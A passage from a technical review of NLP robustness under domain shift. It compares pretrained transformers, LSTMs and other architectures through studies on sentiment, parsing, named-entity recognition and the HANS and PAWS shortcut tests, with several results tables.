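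The zero-shot results in question answering raise the same problem. Fine-tuned models are trained on SQuAD, the reference dataset, but zero-shot models are trained on neither SQuAD nor the other test datasets. Some of the zero-shot models' effective robustness may therefore reflect a low SQuAD score rather than an unusual ability to handle new text.

BERT and an LSTM are easier to compare because both can learn the task from the same labelled examples. But their earlier training still differs, which can distort the measure in either direction. BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages. If this familiarity raises its score on SQuAD more than on product reviews, the line predicts too high a review score for BERT, and the measure understates its robustness. RoBERTa's pretraining text also included news, which could raise its score on the New York Times set. The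 measure would then overstate RoBERTa's robustness, because news was not new to it. Test sets from several sources, some within the pretraining text and some outside it, would help separate the two effects.

### Whether robustness carries over between test sets

If effective robustness is a general property of models, one that does better than expected on one new dataset should tend to do so on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this for natural language inference in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned language models from the OPT and OLMo 2 families on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI. At several points during training, they measured accuracy on the training dataset and on seven others.

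For each shifted dataset d and each point t in training, they computed a residual:

eₜᵈ = sₜᵈ − fᵈ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is accuracy on the training dataset, sₜᵈ is accuracy on dataset d, and fᵈ is a curve that predicts sₜᵈ from sₜ. The residual has the same form as effective robustness, but it compares a model with itself at other points in training rather than with other models. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the residuals for each pair of datasets. A positive correlation means that when a model did better on one dataset than expected from its training-domain accuracy, it tended to do so on the other.

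The correlations followed no general pattern. The same two datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not have more consistent correlations. The scores themselves also varied widely. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, averaged 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Random guessing between the two labels used in this experiment would give 50%.

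Scores so close to chance limit what the correlations can show. If a model is guessing on PAWS throughout training, its residuals there are mostly noise, so they would not correlate with its residuals on other datasets. With only three short training runs per model, random variation could also have a large effect on the results. Boglioni and colleagues compared points within one model's training, so their figures would not show a stable difference between two kinds of model, such as BERT and an LSTM. Their results do undermine the practice of calling a model robust after testing it on a single shifted dataset. The leaderboard results also undermine it, since BERT Large is slightly above the older models' line for product reviews and exactly on it for Reddit posts.

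### Why a shared line does not identify a cause

A line fitted to the scores of a hundred models shows that accuracy on the training domain and accuracy on new text rise together. This is consistent with the accuracy explanation, that BERT does better on new text because it is more accurate on the training domain, but also with other explanations. For example, pretraining might improve reading in general and raise both scores, in which case neither score causes the other.

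Some ways of raising the reference score do not help elsewhere. Three of the models that Miller and colleagues evaluated had trained on SQuAD's public development questions, which developers normally use only to check progress. The development score closely matched the score on the hidden test set for almost all other models, but for these three, training on the answers had changed one score without a matching change in the other. The upward trend across the rest of the collection therefore depends on how developers usually improve their models, through better designs, more data and pretraining, and it might not hold for other methods.

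A model can lie on the line even if pretraining improved it. If pretraining raises both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy along the line, effective robustness does not count any of that improvement.

The ELMo model adds pretrained vectors to DocQA's design, though the two submissions may also differ in other details. It scores 85.9 on SQuAD, 4.9 points above DocQA's 81.0, and 69.2 on Amazon reviews, 8.0 points above DocQA's 61.2. The line through the 19 older models predicts 6.9 of those 8.0 points from the rise on SQuAD. The gain in effective robustness is therefore about one point, although a developer who added ELMo would gain eight points on the reviews.

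## Experiments that separate pretraining from architecture

Most of the comparisons above set a pretrained transformer against an LSTM without pretraining, so they cannot show whether pretraining or architecture matters. Separating the two requires four models: an LSTM and a transformer, each with and without pretraining. Apparently nobody has published a comparison of all four under domain shift. The partial evidence suggests that pretraining matters more than architecture, though most of it comes from tasks other than sentiment analysis.

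### The four models

Let R(a, p) be the shifted-domain score of architecture a, with pretraining (p = 1) or without it (p = 0), at some fixed accuracy on the training domain. In this notation, the pretraining explanation predicts R(a, 1) > R(a, 0) for both architectures, and the architecture explanation predicts R(transformer, p) > R(LSTM, p) for both values of p. Pretraining might also help one architecture more than the other, and the size of that interaction is

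[R(transformer, 1) − R(transformer, 0)] − [R(LSTM, 1) − R(LSTM, 0)]

Ideally, all four models would be the same size, and the two pretrained ones would learn from the same unlabelled text. But pretraining raises accuracy, so the four models cannot have the same labelled examples and also the same training-domain accuracy. The researcher must either give the pretrained models fewer labelled examples or use a fitted line to correct for the difference in accuracy.

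Several studies cover some of the combinations of architecture and pretraining. *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers* (Fried, Kitaev and Klein, 2019) tested an LSTM and a transformer without pretraining, then added BERT. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) pretrained an LSTM and a transformer on the same text. *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari, 2020) compared pretrained LSTMs with LSTMs trained only on the task.

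| | Not pretrained | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Fried and colleagues; Taillé and colleagues | Peters and colleagues; Taillé and colleagues |
| Transformer | Fried and colleagues | All three studies |

*Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) compared transformers with convolutional networks rather than LSTMs, training each with and without pretraining. However, almost all of its tests used text similar to the training data.

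### More pretraining text at equal accuracy

*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) kept the architecture fixed and varied the amount of pretraining. It used three versions of RoBERTa Base, pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens of web text.

To compare the versions at equal accuracy, they fine-tuned each one on subsets of the labelled data, from small to large. Every run gives a training-domain score x and a shifted-domain score y. Between two neighbouring runs, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), linear interpolation estimates the shifted-domain score at any x as

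y = y₁ + (y₂ − y₁) · (x − x₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

Suppose the 1-billion-token version scores 88% on IMDb and 80% on SST-2 after 1,000 labelled reviews, and 90% and 84% after 2,000. Interpolating gives an estimated SST-2 score of 82% at 89% on IMDb. If the 10-million-token version needs 10,000 reviews to reach 89% on IMDb and then scores 78% on SST-2, the extra pretraining adds four points on SST-2 at equal IMDb accuracy. Liu and colleagues retuned the hyperparameters for every subset size so that the settings would not favour one amount of labelled data.

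| Training domain | Shifted test sets | Average robustness with more pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | SNLI, clinical text, HANS | Higher |
| IMDb (sentiment) | SST-2, Amazon film and TV reviews | Higher |
| SQuAD (question answering) | NaturalQuestions, trivia, biomedical questions, the four new SQuAD test sets | About the same |

More pretraining text always reduced the number of labelled examples needed to reach a given accuracy, but it raised average robustness in only two of the three tasks, the same two in which BERT did much better on new text than its training-domain accuracy predicted. On the SQuAD test sets, where accuracy explained most of BERT's advantage, extra pretraining text on average did little besides raise accuracy, although it did raise robustness on BioASQ, the set of biomedical questions.

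The inference result is somewhat less clear because HANS was designed to defeat models that rely on the words two sentences share, not to represent a natural change of source. Part of the average gain may therefore reflect resistance to that shortcut.

Matching models on accuracy also makes them differ in how much labelled data they have seen. At 89% accuracy on IMDb, the version with more pretraining has seen fewer labelled reviews, and it may be more robust partly because it had less chance to pick up their peculiarities. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the question-answering models also needed fewer labelled examples but were no more robust on average. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT Base with each task reworded as a fill-in-the-blank prompt, it needed fewer examples and was more robust on average. Both benefits faded together as the labelled data grew, and disappeared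 at about 1,000 examples for inference and 130 for sentiment.

### Parsers with and without BERT

A constituency parser divides a sentence into nested phrases, such as noun phrases and verb phrases. Its F1 score measures how well those phrases match the ones human annotators marked. Fried and colleagues trained parsers on articles from the *Wall Street Journal* (WSJ) and tested them on the Brown corpus, biomedical text (Genia) and web text (EWT). The In-Order parser reads the sentence with an LSTM, and the Chart parser uses self-attention. Without BERT, neither parser had any pretraining, not even static word embeddings. All scores are averages over five training runs.

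| Test text | In-Order | Chart | In-Order with BERT | Chart with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ (training domain) | 91.47 | 93.27 | 95.71 | 95.64 |
| Brown | 85.60 | 88.04 | 93.53 | 93.10 |
| Genia | 80.31 | 82.68 | 87.75 | 87.54 |
| EWT | 79.07 | 82.22 | 89.27 | 88.72 |

Whether pretraining helped more outside the training domain depends on the measure. BERT raised the Chart parser's F1 by 2.4 points on the WSJ and by 4.9 to 6.5 points elsewhere, so the gap between the WSJ and Brown fell from 5.2 to 2.5 points. Fried and colleagues instead calculated the share of errors that BERT removed, defining error as 100 − F1. For the Chart parser, that share was 35% on the WSJ, 42% on Brown, 28% on Genia and 37% on EWT. They conclude that, by this measure, pretraining generally helped no more outside the training domain than inside it.

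The two results are compatible. The gap is the difference between the error rates on familiar and unfamiliar text, so if BERT removes a third of the errors on both, it also removes a third of the gap. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that pretraining helps with unfamiliar text in particular.

Effective robustness is a third measure. Fried and colleagues also tested two older, non-neural statistical parsers, Berkeley and BLLIP. A least-squares line fitted on the probit scale to the four parsers without pretraining predicts that the Chart parser with BERT will score 90.9 on Brown, 85.8 on Genia and 86.4 on EWT. It scores 2.2, 1.8 and 2.3 points higher. The line is fitted to only four parsers and extends well beyond the best of them, but the advantage is about the same size as BERT Large's 2.2 points on the Amazon questions. In parsing, too, pretraining seems to help on new text mainly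 by raising accuracy in the original domain, with perhaps a small extra benefit.

The extra benefit may depend on what the pretraining text contained. BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and adding it removed the smallest share of errors on Genia's biomedical text, which is unlike either. Fried and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it. In Chinese, adding BERT removed half of the In-Order parser's errors on the training domain but only a quarter on broadcast conversations, and the gap between the two domains stayed at about 16 points.

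Hendrycks and colleagues reject the accuracy explanation partly because of this parsing study, which they cite as evidence that higher accuracy does not directly reduce generalization gaps. Whether the study supports this also depends on the measure. Among the four parsers without pretraining, the most accurate has the largest relative increase in errors on each shifted domain but the smallest gap in points, the measure that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

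### Transformers trained from scratch

Comparing the two parsers without BERT also comes close to testing architecture alone. The Chart parser, which uses self-attention, leads the LSTM-based one by 1.8 points on the WSJ and by 2.4 to 3.2 points elsewhere. On the probit scale, its lead is 0.13 on the WSJ, 0.11 on Brown, 0.09 on Genia and 0.11 on EWT. Self-attention made the parser more accurate, but not more robust than its accuracy would suggest.

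The parsers also build the tree differently. Chart scores each phrase independently, while In-Order's decisions depend on the structure it has already built. This difference probably matters little, because when both use BERT to encode the sentence, In-Order leads by only 0.1 to 0.6 points.

Switching from older methods to an LSTM did not clearly improve robustness either. BLLIP and In-Order have nearly the same WSJ score, 91.48 and 91.47. Their scores on the other three corpora differ by less than a point, and each scores higher on at least one.

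A transformer without pretraining is often too weak for a useful test on the tasks in the earlier benchmarks. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022), Krishna, Garg and colleagues trained the RoBERTa Base architecture from random weights. It scored 31.8% on MNLI, slightly worse than guessing among three labels, and its F1 on SQuAD was 14.9, the same as that of the transformer Yogatama and colleagues trained from scratch. On SST-2, Tay and colleagues' unpretrained transformer scored 78.4%, below the 80.6% that the bag-of-words model scored in the 2020 benchmark.

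These failures are evidence that self-attention alone does not produce BERT's accuracy from a labelled dataset of ordinary size. Self-attention might still make a transformer more robust than an LSTM of equal accuracy, but nobody seems to have tested this for sentiment or inference.

### LSTMs with pretraining

Named-entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Taillé and colleagues trained models for this task on CoNLL, a set of news articles. They tested the models on OntoNotes, which includes news, telephone conversations and web text, and on WNUT, a collection of tweets and online comments. They mapped both test sets' labels to CoNLL's.

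Taillé and colleagues separated the use of context learned in pretraining from the use of context learned from the CoNLL labels. ELMo first computes a vector for each word from its spelling alone, then passes these vectors through pretrained LSTM layers. The researchers tested the word vectors alone and the full ELMo, each with either a new LSTM trained only on the CoNLL labels or a linear layer that ignores context. They kept the pretrained weights of ELMo and BERT Large fixed during task training. The table gives average F1 over five runs.

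| Input to the model | New LSTM trained on the task | CoNLL | OntoNotes | WNUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe and characters | Yes | 89.9 | 77.9 | 27.2 |
| ELMo's word vectors only | No | 83.4 | 75.0 | 35.8 |
| ELMo's word vectors only | Yes | 90.7 | 80.5 | 37.6 |
| Full ELMo | No | 88.7 | 82.2 | 42.4 |
| Full ELMo | Yes | 91.8 | 83.4 | 41.0 |
| BERT Large | Yes | 90.5 | 85.0 | 37.6 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative pair. Both models start from the same word vectors and use a bidirectional LSTM to take account of context, but one LSTM learned from the labelled news articles and the other from unlabelled text. The pretrained LSTM scores 2.0 points lower on CoNLL, the training domain, but 1.7 points higher on OntoNotes and 4.8 points higher on WNUT. Higher accuracy on the training domain therefore cannot explain its gains on new text, and neither can self-attention, which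 both models lack. However, the pretrained LSTM is much larger, so size remains a possible cause.

ELMo's large advantage over GloVe on WNUT is harder to interpret. With the new LSTM, ELMo leads by 13.8 points after training on CoNLL, but it led by almost the same margin, 52.1 to 38.0, when Taillé and colleagues trained both models on WNUT itself. The target drop, which is the gap between a transferred model and one trained on the target domain, is therefore about 11 points for both. On OntoNotes, the target drop is 10.0 points for ELMo and 13.1 for GloVe, so ELMo did transfer better there.

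In the tests of Taillé and colleagues, BERT Large has no consistent advantage over ELMo, although it is several times larger. It scores 1.6 points higher on OntoNotes and 3.4 points lower on WNUT. In the inference tests of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, BERT scored far higher than a model with ELMo. One difference is that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fine-tuned all of BERT's weights, whereas Taillé and colleagues froze them, as they did ELMo's. Some of BERT's advantage elsewhere may therefore come from fine-tuning the whole network, which is also possible with an LSTM.

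Results for sentiment and news classification are more favourable to BERT. Büyüköz (2020), in *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification*, trained classifiers on Indian news and tested them on Chinese news, and also trained on film reviews and tested on customer reviews. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, generalized better than ELMo despite being 30% smaller. ELMo did significantly better on the new sources than naive Bayes and a linear support vector machine, even though these two were about as good as ELMo on familiar text. This suggests that ELMo's advantage on new sources came from pretraining rather than from higher accuracy on familiar text, although the simple classifiers also differ from ELMo in architecture. *Weakly-Supervised Deep Learning for Domain Invariant Sentiment Classification* (2019) also reports that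 ELMo transferred worse than BERT between sentiment datasets.

ELMo and BERT were pretrained on different text with different objectives, so none of these results isolates the effect of architecture. Peters and colleagues removed those differences by pretraining two LSTMs, a transformer and a convolutional network on the same corpus, the 1 Billion Word Benchmark, to predict the next word in both reading directions. They then froze the networks and gave their vectors to ESIM, the LSTM-based inference model. The table gives ESIM's accuracy on the genres in MNLI's training data and on new ones.

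| Source of word vectors | Parameters (millions) | Familiar genres | New genres | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | – | 77.0 | 76.0 | 1.0 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 94 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 0.3 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 153 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 0.4 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 56 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 0.7 |
| Convolutional network, 16 layers | 85 | 78.3 | 77.9 | 0.4 |

The 2-layer LSTM and the transformer are almost equally accurate on familiar genres, and the LSTM does slightly better on new ones. All four pretrained networks lose less accuracy on new genres than GloVe does, which Peters and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining reduces the effect of domain. However, each test has about 10,000 sentence pairs, so random variation in which pairs were chosen could produce a gap of 1.1 points, larger than any in the table. MNLI is poorly suited to comparing robustness, since even the sum of word vectors loses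 almost no accuracy on its new genres.

*Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models* (2018) also pretrained a transformer and an LSTM variant on the same 40 gigabytes of text. After fine-tuning, the transformer was generally more accurate at classifying sentiment and emotion. Each task's scores come from a single source of text, so they are evidence about accuracy but not robustness.

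### Convolutional and state-space models with pretraining

Tay and colleagues trained models with about 230 million parameters each, and the pretrained ones all learned to fill in missing spans of text from the same web corpus, C4. This allows a direct comparison of how much each architecture gains from pretraining. The three convolutional designs differ in how their filters work. The table gives accuracy without pretraining, then with it.

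| Model | IMDb | Gain | SST-2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 84.8 → 94.2 | 9.4 | 78.4 → 92.1 | 13.7 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 85.9 → 93.6 | 7.7 | 81.7 → 92.2 | 10.6 |
| Dilated convolutions | 85.8 → 93.9 | 8.1 | 79.0 → 92.1 | 13.1 |
| Dynamic convolutions | 85.7 → 93.4 | 7.7 | 82.8 → 91.6 | 8.8 |

Pretraining added between 8 and 14 points, while the pretrained architectures differed by less than one point. The transformer gained somewhat more than the others, but it started lower. If the same held for shifted domains, pretraining would explain nearly all of BERT's advantage on film reviews.

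The study's only test under shift is COGS, in which a model learns to translate English sentences into logical formulas and is then tested on new combinations of familiar words and structures. The transformer and the convolutional network both scored 95% on familiar combinations and nearly tied on new ones, at 77.5% and 76.9% respectively. But new combinations of words are a different challenge from a new source of text. Tay and colleagues also don't report separate COGS scores for models with and without pretraining.

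Architecture mattered a lot on sentence pairs. The pretrained convolutional network reached about 75% accuracy on MNLI and the transformer about 84%. Tay and colleagues attribute the difference to the transformer's ability to compare the two sentences directly. When they added one layer of attention between the sentences, the convolutional network's accuracy rose to about 83%. A similar layer might also have helped the older models on STS-B, where BERT had the same advantage.

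More recent work compares transformers with state-space models, which, like LSTMs, can read a text in order while carrying a memory state of fixed size. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, trained Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model, with about 420 million parameters each. They added other pretrained models and analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. For each checkpoint they compared the loss on general text with the loss on reasoning and knowledge tests. Loss is low when the model gives the correct text a high probability. The relation followed a curve of the form

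L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is the loss on general text, L_y is the loss on the tests, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses the model could reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. If two kinds of model follow the same curve, equal performance on general text means equal performance on the tests. This is the same idea as effective robustness.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that Llama and Mamba followed nearly the same curves when trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Changing the pretraining text shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one corpus shifted it slightly. Tokenizers usually had little effect, although one group of downloaded models was an exception, for reasons the researchers did not establish.

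This is the best evidence that pretraining data matters more than architecture, but the situation differs from BERT's. The models received no task training, so there was no training domain for the task and no generalization gap. A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, since Mamba followed the curve on one science test but never did better than guessing. Mamba's results don't necessarily carry over to LSTMs either. In an artificial rule-learning task from *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance* (2025), Mamba and a transformer could handle kinds of rules absent from training, while an LSTM could not.

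### Quantity, diversity and the training recipe

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the quantity of pretraining text cannot fully explain BERT's robustness, because BERT learned from roughly 3 billion tokens and GloVe from roughly 840 billion. These figures overstate the contrast a little, because BERT made about 40 passes over its text and so processed around 130 billion tokens, about a sixth of GloVe's total. But repeated text is less useful than new text, and GloVe still had far more new text.

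A large corpus is not enough by itself, because its benefit also depends on the pretraining method. More text makes GloVe's co-occurrence counts more precise, but GloVe still does not learn how words combine to express a judgement. In the parsing experiments, static word embeddings reduced the In-Order parser's errors on English text by only 7% to 8%, while BERT reduced them by 38% to 55%. *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models* (2021) trained and tested models on scrambled English. Starting from GloVe vectors hardly changed the LSTMs' results, while pretraining did help BERT on classification tasks.

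The quantity of pretraining text may still matter for a model like BERT. Liu and colleagues held the method fixed and found that more text raised average robustness in two tasks. The GloVe comparison is also evidence that diverse text alone does not explain BERT's robustness, a point Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention. GloVe's huge sample of web pages is probably at least as varied as BERT's books and Wikipedia, yet the LSTMs built on GloVe were less robust than BERT on film reviews.

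"Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness" supports the value of diverse pretraining data mainly by comparing BERT Large with RoBERTa, which is about the same size but was pretrained on a larger and more varied corpus. In seven of the paper's eight shifts for film reviews, sentence similarity and news questions, RoBERTa's lead over BERT Large is bigger on the shifted domain than on the training domain. For example, the lead grows from 2.0 to 4.5 points when the domain shifts from SST-2 to IMDb, and from 3.0 to 11.9 when it shifts from Headlines to MSRpar. The exception is the shift from the Daily Mail to CNN.

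But RoBERTa also changed the training recipe, which raised accuracy on MNLI much more than the larger corpus did. If robustness followed the same pattern, most of RoBERTa's advantage would come from the recipe. The RoBERTa paper did not test its intermediate models on shifted domains, so the comparison is much stronger evidence that better pretraining helps than that more diverse text does.

Krishna and colleagues reduced the amount of pretraining text the most. They pretrained a network only on the task's own training texts, without the labels, and then fine-tuned it on the same texts with the labels. They compared it with a network that had no pretraining and with one pretrained on books and Wikipedia, roughly 10 to 500 times as much text. The results below are for the RoBERTa Base architecture and are accuracies, except for SQuAD, where they are F1 scores.

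| Task | No pretraining | Task's own text | Books and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 31.8 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 76.5 | 88.7 | 90.2 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 91.9 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| Amazon (sentiment) | 89.0 | 96.7 | 96.1 |
| SQuAD (question answering) | 14.9 | 67.2 | 81.9 |

On MNLI, pretraining on only the task's own text provides (75.1 − 31.8) / (80.9 − 31.8) = 88% of the usual benefit of pretraining. On news topics and Amazon reviews, it provides slightly more than the usual benefit. The source of the text also mattered little. When ELECTRA, a smaller transformer, was pretrained on a sample of Wikipedia no bigger than the task's own text, its scores on all ten classification datasets were within about 1.5 points of those from pretraining on the task's text. Much of BERT's accuracy on familiar text may therefore come from training to predict missing words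 rather than from the breadth of its pretraining text.

Krishna and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" to mean pretraining on one dataset, then fine-tuning and testing on another. They give no results for models tested on a source absent from their task training, where the models might well behave differently. Models with different pretraining have different strengths despite similar scores on familiar text. When one network was pretrained on MNLI's own text and another on a broad corpus, only one of the two was right on 14.8% of MNLI examples, compared with 6.4% to 6.9% for two networks with the same pretraining.

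### Comparisons still missing

The most important missing experiment is to pretrain an LSTM on BERT's text and then fine-tune the whole network. ULMFiT, a pretrained LSTM from 2018, is already fine-tuned this way, but there seems to be no published comparison of ULMFiT and BERT under domain shift. Such a comparison on film reviews, with both models pretrained on BERT's text, would show whether ELMo's weaker results come from its architecture or from how researchers used it.

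For sentiment, there is also no shifted-domain comparison of an LSTM and a transformer that both lack pretraining. Most labelled datasets are too small to train a transformer from scratch, but the large set of Amazon reviews may be big enough. The small ELECTRA network, trained on it from random weights, reached 93.9% accuracy. Researchers could train an LSTM to the same accuracy and then test both models on film or restaurant reviews.

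Two further tests need no new pretraining, because Tay and colleagues and Krishna and colleagues released their pretrained models. The first is to fine-tune the convolutional networks and transformers on SST-2, where their accuracies are almost equal, and test them on IMDb. The second is to fine-tune on Amazon reviews the two networks that scored 96.7% and 96.1% there, and test them on another source. If the network pretrained only on Amazon reviews did much worse on the other source, the breadth of the pretraining text would matter for robustness even where it adds nothing to accuracy on Amazon reviews.

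## How pretrained models learn from rare counterexamples

The experiments above suggest that pretraining matters more than architecture, but they don't explain how it helps. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) propose in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretrained models learn more from the few training examples on which a common shortcut fails. Their evidence comes from test sets designed so that the shortcut fails.

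### A shortcut that usually works

In natural language inference data, a sentence usually follows from another if the two share most of their words. For example, "The doctor mentioned the manager" follows from "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran". A model can therefore label many pairs correctly by checking for shared words. This shortcut fails when the first sentence is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the second is "The doctor paid the actor". The first contains every word of the second, but it means that the actor paid the doctor.

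In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data that support this shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so a model that always answers "entailment" (the label for "follows") on such pairs is right 89% of the time. The exceptions are weak evidence against the shortcut, because in 133 of them only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation.

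The researchers then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence templates. In every pair, the first sentence contains all the words of the second, but the second follows in only half of the pairs. HANS has three groups of pairs:

- **Lexical overlap:** the second sentence reuses words from anywhere in the first.
- **Subsequence:** the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
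- **Constituent:** the second sentence is a complete clause of the first, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

A model that relies entirely on the shortcut scores 50% on HANS, because the shortcut fails on half the pairs. Three linguists averaged 97%. On the pairs where the shortcut fails, ESIM and the attention-based model DA averaged at most 3% in each group, and BERT Base averaged 4% to 16%. SPINN, an unpretrained model that follows each sentence's grammatical structure, reached 10% on the constituent group, so a suitable architecture can also help a little.

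*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduces a similar test for paraphrase detection. In QQP, a dataset of Quora questions, about 80% of the pairs with the same words are paraphrases. PAWS adds pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". A program swaps words and keeps the sentences that a language model rates as natural, and five people then judge whether each pair has the same meaning. A model that always answers "paraphrase" would be correct on about 31% of the Quora-based pairs.

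### Accuracy on HANS and PAWS

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on HANS, then fine-tuned them on QQP and tested them on PAWS. They also trained BERT Base's architecture from random weights. Their scores are averages over five runs of 20 epochs (passes over the training data) each. The ESIM scores and the first BERT Base row come from earlier papers.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
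|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT Base architecture, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base, earlier papers | 84.0 | 53.8 | 90.5 | 33.5 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, the unpretrained transformer does no better than the LSTM-based ESIM, and both score what a model using only the shortcut would score. Every pretrained model does better. Moving from the base to the large version adds 8.9 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa leads BERT by 11.6 points at the base size and 5.7 at the large size. Tu and colleagues attribute this lead to RoBERTa's larger pretraining corpus. Liu, Kumar and colleagues found that increasing only the amount of pretraining text raised average robustness on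 natural language inference, but RoBERTa's training recipe may also have contributed to its lead.

Pretraining does not consistently help on PAWS. BERT Base and BERT Large both score below the unpretrained transformer, and RoBERTa Base scores only two points above it.

### Removing the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs in MNLI that resemble the difficult half of HANS, about one in 540. (This is more than the 261 in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, perhaps because the two studies used different matching rules.) To test whether BERT learns from these pairs, they calculated the overlap of every non-entailment pair:

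overlap = words of the second sentence that also occur in the first / all words of the second sentence

They removed the pairs with the highest overlap, retrained the models, and repeated this with more and more pairs removed. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random pairs.

Removing random pairs hardly affected accuracy on HANS, while removing high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models did about as badly as the unpretrained ones, though RoBERTa Large did slightly better. If the 6.4% is a share of all training data, as the chart's caption suggests, that is about 25,000 pairs. Most of those overlap only partly, so the models may learn from partly overlapping pairs as well as from the 727 that overlap completely.

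In the paraphrase experiment, training BERT Base on QQP together with three inference datasets raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 non-paraphrase pairs with identical words from QQP lowered it to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. QQP accuracy was 91.3% in all three cases of joint training, so it can't explain the drop in PAWS accuracy to 38.2%, which came from removing fewer than one in a thousand training examples.

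The results by group also fit the proposed mechanism. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI are of the lexical overlap kind, and BERT Base scores highest on that group in HANS, at 75.8%, compared with 59.1% on the constituent group and 52.7% on the subsequence group.

Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model learn from patterns that are rare in its task data, but does not let it handle patterns that are absent. One possible reason is that BERT already represents much of the grammar it needs. Lovering and colleagues, as summarised in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), found that a feature's influence on a model's decisions is predicted by how easy it is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. If BERT's vectors already distinguish the payer from the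 person paid, a few examples may be enough to link that distinction to the label. An LSTM would also have to learn the distinction itself.

### When counterexamples are too few or plentiful

QQP contains only 247 pairs like the difficult ones in PAWS, and these are harder to learn from than examples like those in HANS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, against 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar. When Tu and colleagues trained pretrained models on about 12,000 examples from each test set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. HANS is partly easier because its training and test pairs come from the same 30 templates.

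Some models without a pretrained network do nearly as well as BERT when trained on thousands of counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues added 11,988 PAWS pairs to QQP's training data. DIIN, one of their comparison models, uses GloVe vectors and a convolutional network that compares the words of the two sentences.

| Model | QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
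| Bag of words and word pairs | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT Base | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

DIIN comes within 1.2 points of BERT, with about 590,000 parameters to BERT's 110 million. The two also improved at a similar rate. With 6,000 PAWS pairs, each rose from about 30 to 74 on a measure that combines precision and recall. When counterexamples are plentiful, then, a good way of comparing the sentences can replace most of pretraining's benefit, which limits the pretraining explanation. Tu and colleagues did not test DIIN with only a few hundred counterexamples, the case in which they expect pretraining to matter most.

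In a similar experiment on inference in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data but withheld some templates for testing. ESIM and BERT both scored 100% on a withheld template that swaps subject and object. On withheld sentences such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", which does not imply that the banker called the tourists, BERT scored 84% and ESIM 4%. Both scored 0% on withheld passive sentences where the shortcut fails. BERT could apply what it learned to more new sentence types than ESIM, but not to all of them.

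### Longer fine-tuning

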